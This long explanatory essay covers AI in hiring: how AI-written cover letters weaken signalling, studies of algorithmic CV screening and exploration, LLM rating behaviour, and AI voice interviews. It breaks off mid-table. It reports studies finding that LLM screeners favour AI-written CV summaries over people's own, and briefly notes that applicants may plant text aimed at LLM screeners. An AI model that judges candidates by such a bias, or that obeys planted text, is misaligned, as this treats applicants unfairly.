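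Instead of limiting applications, Greenhouse lets a job seeker mark one vacancy a month, across all the companies on its platform, as their top choice. People have used this feature, called "My Dream Job", nearly half a million times, and Chait says they get hired at about five times the rate of other applicants. That is the company's own figure, not the result of a trial. People presumably choose jobs they have a good chance of getting, so many of them would have done better than average anyway. With 254 applicants per advert, the average chance of being hired is at most about 0.4%, and five times that is about 2%.

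A token is fairer than a fee because it doesn't depend on how much money an applicant has. It is most useful to people who know which employers might hire them, and job seekers often don't know this. It does little for somebody who needs any job by the end of the month and has no preferred employer.

Employers can also make applying take longer. Chait hopes that giving every applicant an AI interview will stop people from applying for thousands of jobs at once. But careful applicants may drop out too. *Better Together* (2025) found that 75% of applicants dropped out when they had to do a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. The paper also cites a trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview, evaluated by AI, reduced the number who continued by about 53%. The requirement especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants. Hempton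 has considered asking for a handwritten page, which AI could still draft, but calls this a solution born of desperation.

The oldest alternative is to hire through personal contacts. Sanjay Beri, chief executive of the security company Netskope, told Fortune that building a relationship with an insider is now the only reliable way to get a job. He advises people who are young, hungry and child-free to go out and network two or three times a week. Parents of small children, people who have just moved to the country and people whose friends are all out of work would struggle to follow this advice. Referrals give an employer information that a chatbot can't easily fake, but Bronte was looking for people from unusual backgrounds, who are unlikely to know anyone at an investment firm.

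## What a cover letter tells an employer once AI can write it

A cover letter used to be informative partly because it took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of such signals in 1973, using education as the example. A degree can reveal ability even if the student learns nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. Likewise, a cover letter can reveal ability if able applicants find it easier to write.

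Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 30 of them are able, and the employer has time to call back 30. A callback is worth 2 to any applicant. On the same scale, the time and effort of writing a letter tailored to the job come to 1 for able applicants and 4 for everyone else, because people who know the work can work out what to say more quickly. If the employer calls back only those who send a tailored letter, an able applicant gains 2 − 1 = 1 by writing one, while anyone else would lose 2. Only able applicants therefore write one, so the employer can use the letters to identify them.

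If AI cuts the effort of writing a letter to 0.1 for everybody, all 100 applicants write one. An employer that picks 30 letters at random will find about nine able people, the same 30% share as among all applicants.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters sent | 30 | 100 |
| Able people among the 30 called back | 30 | 9 |
| Average gain of an able applicant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average gain of another applicant | 0 | 0.5 |
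| Total cost of the letters | 30 | 10 |

Applicants as a group are better off because they get the same number of callbacks and put less effort into letters. But the able applicants lose half their gain, and most of the employer's callbacks go to less able applicants.

Making letters easier to write does not always have this effect. If AI cut the effort of writing one to 0.1 for able applicants but only to 2.5 for the others, the others would still not write, because a callback is worth only 2 to them. A letter would prove ability as well as before, and able applicants would spend a tenth of the effort on it.

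### Ability, interest and clarity

A letter can also signal interest. Suppose that two equally good nurses could each write to a children's hospital, and that a letter takes 1 unit of effort. A callback is worth 2 units to the nurse who has always wanted to work with children and 0.5 to the one who is applying everywhere, so only the first will write. Bronte's old habit of interviewing people who had tailored their CVs to the firm relied partly on this signal. The signal also fails when a letter takes only 0.1 units of effort, because both nurses will then send one.

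Writing can also make real skills easier to see. An electrician's CV might be so muddled that an employer can't tell whether she is qualified to work on high-voltage equipment. If software tidies it, the employer learns whether she is, and it doesn't matter that the tidying took no effort.

Help with writing therefore makes employers worse informed if they were judging applicants by the effort put into a letter, but better informed if bad writing was hiding facts about the applicants. How people do after they are hired can show which is happening. If the help conceals a lack of ability, employers should be less satisfied with the hires who received it.

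### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence that letters worked as signals comes from Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). They studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com, an online labour market, from January 2021 to July 2024. Applicants there send a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter, and name their price. The prices let researchers express the value of a good letter in dollars.

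Galdin and Silbert had an LLM grade the proposals on nine questions, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the advert and understood how complex the task was. Four were about general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. Points for tailoring counted double, but a proposal lost them all if it was more than 96% identical to another from the same worker. The final score ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the LLM's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

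Before ChatGPT, raising a cover letter's tailoring score by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary, here about three points) improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering their price by $25.67, a large amount for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers valued tailoring but showed no measurable willingness to pay for general quality, which suggests that they were looking for effort devoted to their own job.

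Half of applicants applied within 42 seconds of opening the advert. But the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert interpret tailoring as a signal of ability. It could also signal interest, because someone who wants a job more may take more care over both the application and the work.

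In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, the ones that workers spent longer on scored lower. Tailoring also stopped predicting how well the job would go. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers can't see how long a worker spent.

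By the spring of 2024, a standard deviation of tailoring was worth $14.85 to an applicant. Scores had become more spread out by then, so the value of each point had fallen even more, by almost two thirds. Other things changed over these years, including the number of applications per job, which more than doubled. But the average score of the same workers jumped just when the site launched its tool, so AI is very likely the main cause of the change in the letters.

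### What the writing tool did for its users

Only members on the site's more expensive plans could use the tool. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared how results changed for workers with and without access. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advert.

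Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been generic. It also seems to have raised the callback rate from about 7.4% to 7.8%, a relative increase of 5%. But in their November 2026 revision, Cui and co-authors call this result suggestive rather than robust, because it does not hold up if callback rates for workers with and without access were already diverging slightly for other reasons.

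The change in employers' behaviour is much clearer. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, starting in the first month, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link to callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. People who wrote their own letters therefore lost some of the benefit too, although some of them may have used ChatGPT. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring more than others did, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

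Most users of the tool barely edited its drafts, and they sent more than three quarters of them within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. The average chance was 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal. People probably spend more time on applications for jobs that suit them.

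Across the market as a whole, the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed the same over the five months after the launch, and so did wages. This is consistent with employers finding other ways to choose applicants, but it doesn't show that they chose equally good people.

### Simulating a market without informative letters

Nobody can observe ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how losing cover letters would affect who gets hired. They modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters, so employers could see only prices and a few facts such as each worker's country and reputation. Without the letters, simulated employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

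The changes also depended on what workers needed to be paid to make the job worth their while:

| Change in the chance of being hired | Cheapest fifth of workers | Most expensive fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers on the site tend to need somewhat higher pay, so they are at a disadvantage when they can't demonstrate their ability and have to compete on price. The group that is both least able and most expensive has the largest percentage gain in hiring, but only because employers hired so few of its members before.

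In the simulation, wages fall by 5% and hires per job by 1.5%. Workers' overall benefit falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend effort on letters. Employers gain less than 1%, because the savings on wages slightly more than make up for hiring less able workers.

These numbers are closer to a worst case than to a description of the present market. The simulation makes letters worthless and gives employers no replacement for them, whereas tailored letters were still worth something to applicants in 2024. Its estimates of each worker's ability are based on their price and the effort they put into the proposal, so they depend on Spence's theory having been correct for this market. The fall in wages is the easiest prediction to compare with real data, and Cui and colleagues found no such fall, though they looked at only a few months.

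### Better letters, but no more interviews

Freelance coding is an unusual job market because employers can look up an applicant's past ratings. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment with entry-level jobs, for which applicants have little history to show. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT and ten minutes of training in using it, while the other students had no access to LLMs. Two recruiters from the firm then graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

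ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by about 0.2 standard deviations, and by more for weaker applicants. But recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview the applicant. Their decisions depended mainly on the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. ChatGPT improved the standard parts, such as the introduction, but not the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, even though students repeatedly asked it for help with that. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, and recruiters did not find the letters clearer overall.

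With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on interviews, and the recruiters were giving ratings rather than filling actual vacancies. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model could ask an applicant why they want the job and use the answers to write a more personal letter. But if every applicant's motivation came across well, recruiters would have even less basis for choosing between them.

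In a second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the same letters. They were no better than chance at detecting which writers had access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them, average ratings didn't change, but recruiters became more favourable to the best letters written without AI. People who write well might therefore benefit if they could prove that they had done it themselves. (An LLM that screens applications may have the opposite taste and prefer text written by an LLM.)

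Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their results in a simulated labour market, where firms discount all applications because they know some are inflated. The resulting mismatches reduced efficiency by up to 0.8%. Like Galdin and Silbert's figures, this is an estimate from a model rather than an observed loss.

### When AI makes expertise easier to see

AI could also make applications more informative if it helps experts more than novices, as Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. Suppose an expert's pitch for a job scores 7 and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds one point for the expert and three for the novice, both score 8 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds three for the expert and one for the novice, the gap grows from 2 points to 4. Experts may gain more because they know what to ask for and can spot wrong answers.

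In experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared these judgments with each writer's background. ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and errors in judging expertise rose by 4–9%. Evaluators also wanted 6–9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks.

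Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts considerably more than non-experts, and evaluators judged the writers' expertise more accurately. Presumably many of these experts had plenty to say but struggled to express it in English.

The model also gives a sense of how much letters revealed in the first place. An employer's average squared error in judging expertise is

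(1 − ρ²) · σ²,

where σ² measures how much expertise varies among applicants and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. On Freelancer.com before LLMs, Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between ability and their score for proposals. Since 0.55² is about 0.30, the proposals would have removed roughly 30% of an employer's uncertainty and left the other 70%. A letter was useful but far from proof, unlike in Spence's tidy example.

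### Why help with CVs raised hiring in 2021

An experiment from 2021 seems to contradict much of this. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton randomly gave some job seekers in an online labour market a writing assistant for their CVs, which mainly corrected spelling and grammar in text they had already written. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI in training and selection, the assistant raised hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. If good writing had been an important signal of ability, the assistant would have got weaker people hired, and employers should have noticed.

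The most likely explanation is that the assistant made real skills easier to see. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out several differences from their own experiment that support this. The CVs left much less to fake, because they were about 70 words long and described work experience, while the Dutch letters averaged 430 words and were mainly about motivation and soft skills. The job seekers' writing also needed much more correction. Only a fifth of them came from English-speaking countries, and the group's error rate without help was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% among the Dutch students, who had all studied in English.

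Employers in 2021 also had no reason to suspect that software had written an application. By 2024 they had reason to, and on Freelancer.com they gave less weight even to letters that the site's AI had not written. In an experiment, helping some applicants while employers still trust what they read can produce a real benefit that shrinks once every applicant has the tool and employers know it.

If clear English helps people get hired, employers on Freelancer.com should have been willing to pay for it, but Galdin and Silbert found that a cover letter's general quality had no measurable effect on what employers would pay. Their score for general quality combined English with tone, skills and experience, and employers could learn about experience from a worker's profile, so the score may have hidden a benefit from clear English alone. Employers hiring coders may also care less about grammar than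 other employers do.

The two sets of findings are consistent if AI's effect depends on what the writing was for. A good engineer who writes poor English stands to gain from AI, as does an employer who would otherwise have overlooked her, while an applicant who used to get noticed by taking trouble over each application stands to lose.

### Reviews, tests and recommendations

On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' past reviews after the site introduced its writing tool. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers. Newcomers' share of applications has also grown. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, people who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

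Reviews only partly replace letters. A good reputation predicts that a worker will finish a job with five stars, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation, country and the other facts employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability between applicants. Reviews seem to help employers avoid unreliable people but give them little information about who would be best for a particular job. Employers in most other job markets don't have reviews.

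Employers can also watch people work. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that hiring for more valuable jobs may require live conversations and perhaps live tests. She also suggested hiring someone for the first 10% of a project before offering the rest. That is a sensible way to choose a web designer, but it is harder on someone who would have to leave a permanent job for the trial.

A test that applicants take at home has the same weakness as a letter. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers tests that mix routine and creative work. Once AI is good enough at the routine part, weaker applicants can complete it with as little effort as stronger ones, and a mostly routine test no longer separates them. An employer hiring programmers might then ask applicants to decide what a program should do instead of having them write standard code. This helps only while AI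 is worse than a good applicant at the second task, and that gap is closing quickly. Supervised tests without AI avoid the problem, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that they may restore a signal's value. They are less suitable if the job involves using AI all day.

Personal recommendations can still work as signals for the reason Spence gave. An employee who recommends a friend risks embarrassment if the friend does the job badly, so recommending a bad candidate is riskier than recommending a good one. The employee still takes that risk when AI drafts the recommendation. None of these studies measured whether employers now rely more on referrals.

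### Demanding more effort as proof

An employer could also raise its standards and ask for longer letters or more elaborate assignments. This often fails, for reasons Qian and Yu show in their October 2026 model of applicants who differ in how easily they can embellish.

In a simple version of the model, an applicant with true quality x can present a quality of r at a cost of

((r − x)/θ)²,

where θ is their skill at embellishing. Getting the job is worth 1, so nobody will embellish by more than θ, and an applicant can meet the employer's standard only if x + θ is at least that high.

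Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the employer wants the better half. If AI gives everyone an embellishing skill of exactly 10, a standard of 10.5 selects the right people, since only those with a quality of at least 0.5 can reach it. All the applications are wildly but equally exaggerated. But even the best applicant uses up 0.95², or about 90%, of what the job is worth in meeting the standard.

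If people differ in their skill at embellishing, the standard also stops selecting the right people. The table shows who passes when half of all applicants do:

| Range of embellishing skill | Standard | Best applicants who pass | Worst applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 for everyone | 10.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0 to 100 | 50.5 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

In the last case, the employer has in effect tested how well applicants embellish, so it might as well rely on credentials and work history.

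A demanding standard can still identify a few good people. When skill ranges from 0 to 10, 5% of the very best applicants can reach a standard of 10.5, but nobody in the worse half can, however good they are at embellishing. This is why Qian and Yu's optional assignment for people with weaker records can work, although, as before, those who pass use up at least 90% of what they gain from the job.

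The model's assumption that skill at embellishing is unrelated to the job is less reasonable for marketing staff than for surgeons, since marketing staff may spend much of their day getting good text out of an LLM. If people who are better at using AI are also better at the job, an impressive application remains informative, as it did for experts from non-English-speaking countries in Cowgill and colleagues' study. But applications could lose their value even faster than the model predicts if AI helps weaker applicants most, as it did in the Dutch experiment.

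## Ranking applicants: how well software picks, and what it cannot learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied the decision of whom to interview at a large American company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Each vacancy attracted about 200 applications. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, and nine in ten interviews still ended without a hire.

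A good pick could be someone who passes the interview, accepts the offer, does the job well or stays in it. These aims can conflict, since the applicant most likely to pass may also have other offers. At this company 1.1% of applicants got an offer but only 0.6% joined, so even a model that predicted offers perfectly would have led the company to interview many people who never joined. Employers also have the least data on the outcomes they care about most. Li and colleagues trained their models on the records of 48,719 applicants, of whom 2,617 had an interview and only 296 had a performance rating.

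### Nobody knows how the rejected would have done

Recruiters and interviewers chose those 296 people, so the group is not a random sample. The outcome a model should learn to predict (the label) exists only for people whom somebody selected, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem.

Suppose an insurer interviews graduates freely but interviews people without a degree only if one of its managers has worked with them. If six out of ten of those non-graduates do well, a model trained on the insurer's records may put the success rate of all non-graduates at 60%. However many records the insurer collects this way, they will not show how well non-graduates unknown to its managers would do, and those are the people who will be sending in CVs.

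Some common ways of handling the missing outcomes of applicants who were never interviewed make the problem worse. One is to train the model to predict whether a recruiter would interview the person. This provides a label for every applicant, but the model learns to imitate the recruiters, including their mistakes. Another is to count everyone who had no interview as a failure. If a recruiter interviews 10 of 100 non-graduates and five succeed, the model learns a success rate of 5% for non-graduates, although 50% of those interviewed succeeded. Li and colleagues trained their models only on people who had interviews, which avoids both errors but still leaves the other applicants' outcomes unknown.

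Researchers can get around the problem by following all the applicants, including those who end up elsewhere. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment from Monash University, did this and found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. But success elsewhere also depends on what other employers like, so it is only a rough guide to how someone would have done in the job they applied for.

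### Interviewing people in order to learn

An employer can also fill the gap by interviewing some people it knows little about. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of applicants from university A succeed, based on 1,000 past cases, and that 28% from university B do, based on only 20. If the employer ranks applicants by these averages, it will always pick A's graduates and never find out whether B's true rate is 15% or 40%, since 20 cases are too few to rule out either.

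The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the estimated success rate and n is the number of cases. It comes to about 1.4 percentage points for A and 10 points for B. If the employer adds one standard error to each average, A scores 31.4% and B scores 38%, so B gets the next interviews. If B's success rate stays at 28%, its standard error shrinks as cases accumulate, and A overtakes it again after about 170 cases. If B turns out to succeed 40% of the time, the employer has found a good source of staff that it would otherwise have ignored.

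Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must choose between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best. Exploitation means playing the machine with the best record, and exploration means trying the others to learn about them. Li and colleagues built a CV-screening model that explores. It ranks applicants by

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 · B,

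where B is larger for applicants who differ more from those in the training data. For a single yes-or-no feature that 20 out of 1,000 past interviewees had, B would be about 0.22 for an applicant with the feature and 0.005 for one without. Once 200 out of 1,000 had it, B would fall to 0.06 for an applicant with the feature.

The researchers compared this model with a standard one that ranks by predicted chance alone, and with the recruiters' actual choices in 2018 and early 2019. All three methods picked the same number of people.

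| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The standard model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. It had no diversity target. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the Black or Hispanic share of interviews fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and hiring rates dropped only slightly.

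### How reliable the estimates are

The hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates, because neither model actually chose anyone. The researchers calculated them by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled the models' picks. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had turned people away because of weaknesses that were missing from the data.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters could spot hidden weaknesses, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees, but their interviewees were no more likely to get hired. Recruiters also had little information beyond what was in the data, since they never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters.

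Another comparison used only people who had been interviewed, so their real outcomes were known. The researchers estimated how strongly recruiters would have favoured each person and compared this ranking with the standard model's. Of the people in the top quarter of at least one ranking, only 13% were in the top quarter of both, while two unrelated rankings would share about 14%. Of those in only the recruiters' top quarter, 7% were hired, compared with 18% of those in only the model's.

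The study is weaker evidence that exploration improves a model's picks over time. The exploring model could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got five results. Li and colleagues found no sign that either model improved over the 16 months, but they did find that the company lost little by giving unusual applicants a chance. They also measured success by whether the company hired someone, so if its interviewers judged applicants badly, the models learned to do the same.

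### When managers overrule the score

Employers often give managers a score for each applicant and let them ignore it, on the theory that a manager may know something the score doesn't reflect. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this theory at 15 firms with simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay.

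The firms introduced an online questionnaire that scored each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in the past. They started using it at different times in different places, and comparing these places suggests that it lengthened the average hire's stay by about 25%. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, but those whose rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had overruled the test because they had better information, the ones who did so most often should have hired the people who stayed longest.

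Managers sometimes chose a red applicant over a green or yellow one, then hired the passed-over applicant in a later month. The applicants hired later stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicants. Managers who made many exceptions also did not seem to get more productive workers. But this was not an experiment, and the data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looked as if he had ignored the test. Managers may also have more useful knowledge about applicants for complex jobs.

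*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company that trained a model to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In randomly chosen cases, the company let the model overrule its human screeners. The interviewers did not know who had picked each candidate. Candidates picked only by the model were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than those picked by both the model and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and they were more productive once hired. The gains came from unusual candidates, such as those without a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college.

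A model could learn to value such people from the records of recruiters who were biased against them because, Cowgill argues, the recruiters were inconsistent. A recruiter who always rejects graduates of unknown colleges produces no data on how they do in interviews. A recruiter with the same prejudice but changeable moods might interview 20 out of 1,000. If half of those pass, compared with 30% of other interviewees, the records contain evidence against the prejudice. In Cowgill's theory, a model trained on the choices of a biased and very consistent recruiter would copy the bias or make it worse.

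Screeners who learned what the model had recommended tended to defer to it. Deferring made sense in Cowgill's setting, where human opinions added almost nothing to the model's predictions, but it means employers can't count on people to catch the software's errors. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better software can lead to worse decisions, because it gives people less reason to pay attention. Suppose a program judges 80% of applicants correctly and a recruiter corrects half of its errors, which brings the total to 90%. If a new version judges 88% correctly but the recruiter stops checking, accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 528 people in which advice from a racially biased AI limited their independence when they screened CVs.

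### What an LLM weighs in a profile

The successful models at these companies learned from the employers' own records of who did well. If an employer instead asks a general-purpose LLM to rate CVs, the LLM doesn't inherit the gaps in that employer's records, but it also has no evidence of who succeeded there.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how candidates' characteristics affected one LLM's ratings. The researchers, who work at the European freelance marketplace Malt, invented 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that Malt used, rate the chance of a hire from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 combinations. Every characteristic appeared in combination with every other, so comparing average scores across the variations of one characteristic shows its effect alone. The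 baseline for these comparisons was a near-ideal candidate.

| Difference from the baseline candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the client wants five | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the site | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants to work remotely on an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Similar technical skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

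Adding up such effects accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores, so the LLM behaved much like a simple points system. By this arithmetic, a newcomer with exactly the right skills, a year of experience and no reputation scores about 3.5 points below the baseline, while an established developer with the wrong skills scores only 0.7 below it. Some clients would rank the newcomer higher. The LLM also gave lower scores to people who charged less than the client's budget. In one explanation it wrote that a low rate might indicate limited experience, although the profile already stated how much experience the person had.

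### Same applicants, different order

When the researchers ran the same request three times, only 2.48% of the pairs received different scores, and no score changed by more than a point. For a vacancy with 254 applicants, that would affect about six people.

Asking a model the same question again is an easy test of stability, because its judgments can also change with the form of the question. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to compare profiles side by side, it gave more weight to skills, and also to characteristics such as gender and ethnic origin. Scoring applicants and ranking them can therefore produce different results, though an employer might well assume they are the same task.

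The order of the CVs in the prompt can also change the result. Du and Liu add that LLMs that rank a whole list at once often do worse than simpler methods unless the list is very short. The result can also depend on how the software extracts the answer. Some programs use the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its answer, which often point to a different option from the one the model then names.

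Repeating a ranking with the CVs in a different order also shows which applicants are effectively tied, because they make the shortlist only in some orders. A person could look at those applicants more closely.

There is less evidence on how far LLMs agree with recruiters. Hoffmann and colleagues note that earlier comparisons have produced conflicting results and often rely on data that can't separate one cause from another. They have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that would show recruiters the same invented profiles. The recruiters would have a reason to answer honestly because they would later receive recommendations of real freelancers based on their answers.

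### CVs in the screener's own style

An LLM that screens CVs may also respond to how they are written, which matters because LLMs now write so many of them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs from before LLMs were in wide use and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's original and chose the stronger one.

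The researchers measured the bias as the probability of choosing the model's version minus the probability of choosing the human one. After they adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the bias was 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means it chose its own version about 91% of the time and the human one 9%, and at least 67% for the other large models. The bias was usually smaller when the models had only polished the person's own summary.

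The term "self-preference" may be too narrow. GPT-4o tended to prefer summaries by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to its own, which suggests that much of the effect is a preference for the way LLMs write in general. Better writing could also explain part of it, but models chose their own summaries even when human readers had judged the original to be better.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Applicants whose summaries were written by the screening model were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than those who had written their own. This probably overstates the advantage in practice. Each simulated pool contained five people, each entered twice with different summaries, so every CV with a human-written summary competed with an otherwise identical one. Real applicants also differ in their experience, which had by far the largest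 effect on scores in the Malt study. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Having GPT-4o vote with two much smaller models, which had little or no such bias, reduced the bias from 82% to 30%. Most of that improvement could come from adding chance to the decision. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, the version GPT-4o wrote would still win about 70% of the votes, and the bias would fall to 41%. Adding chance would also weaken the influence of applicants' qualifications.

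Applicants may also try to manipulate an LLM screener directly, with text meant for the software and not for a human reader.

### A benchmark that is easy to beat

There is fairly strong evidence that models trained on an employer's own results can choose interviewees better than recruiters. The best evidence is Cowgill's experiment, and studies by Li's and Hoffman's teams support the same conclusion using different jobs and measures of success.

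Yet the software didn't have to be very accurate to beat recruiters whose preferences had almost no relation to who got hired. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who wasn't, Li's standard model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time in its initial test, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues cite a study of technical recruiting in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. None of these experiments compared software with recruiters who had ten minutes per CV, clear criteria and regular feedback on how their choices turned out.

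An employer that won't pay for such recruiters can reasonably ignore that objection, because it has to choose between the software and the recruiters it has. But it might not need complicated software. Cowgill found that a simple formula with a few variables gave 70–90% of the complex model's benefit, though the right weights might have been impossible to find without building that model first.

Weak human screening is a bigger problem for anyone who evaluates an LLM by how often it agrees with recruiters. If recruiters' choices are close to random, an LLM that matches them perfectly is no use. Zhao and Wei also warn against treating human agreement as the truth.

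Replacing recruiters with software also removes the inconsistency that Cowgill's model learned from. A model that applies the same rule to every CV will keep rejecting the same kinds of people, so its next set of training data will contain nothing about them. One solution is the exploring model, and a cruder one is to reserve a few interviews for applicants the software would reject. If a company that holds 300 interviews a year gave 15 of them to randomly chosen rejects, it would lose at most about five hires, assuming the standard model's success rate. After a few years, it would have some idea of how often the software was wrong.

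## Interviews conducted by AI

Software that ranks CVs can use only what applicants have put in them. An interview produces new information, but it takes up a recruiter's time, so most employers interview only a few applicants. If software conducts the interviews, an employer can interview thousands of applicants.

People use the term "AI interview" for three arrangements. In the first, software asks the questions and a person judges the answers. In the second, applicants record themselves answering fixed questions, and software scores the recordings. In the third, software both holds the conversation and scores it. Evidence about one arrangement doesn't necessarily apply to another, since software that asks good questions may still score the answers poorly.

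### How a voice interviewer works

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a voice interviewer as three connected systems. A speech recognition program breaks the applicant's speech into phonetic units and works out the most likely words. An LLM takes this text and writes what the interviewer says next. A text-to-speech program then determines the pronunciation, stress, intonation and pace, and generates the sound.

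The LLM follows an interview guide, which lists the topics to cover and their order. For a call-centre job, the interview might start with where the applicant lives and which shifts they can work, then move on to career goals, experience and education. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, the LLM can follow up on answers. If an applicant mentions that she left her last job in March, it can ask what she has been doing since.

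Mistakes carry over from one program to the next. If the speech recognition program turns "I can't work nights" into "I can work nights", the LLM will respond sensibly to the wrong answer, and the transcript will contain the error. Background noise, fast speech and unfamiliar accents make these errors more likely. Delays also add up across the three programs, and long pauses can make an applicant nervous. Developers have to stop the LLM from going off topic or inventing facts about the job. Applicants may also try to trick it by reading from a script.

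### An experiment with 70,000 applications

Jabarian and Henkel tested such a system at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. A random draw assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two.

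Anna told applicants at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

PSG's own recruiters had low expectations. In a survey, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% that the people hired through them would be less likely to stay. The results were better than that:

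| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

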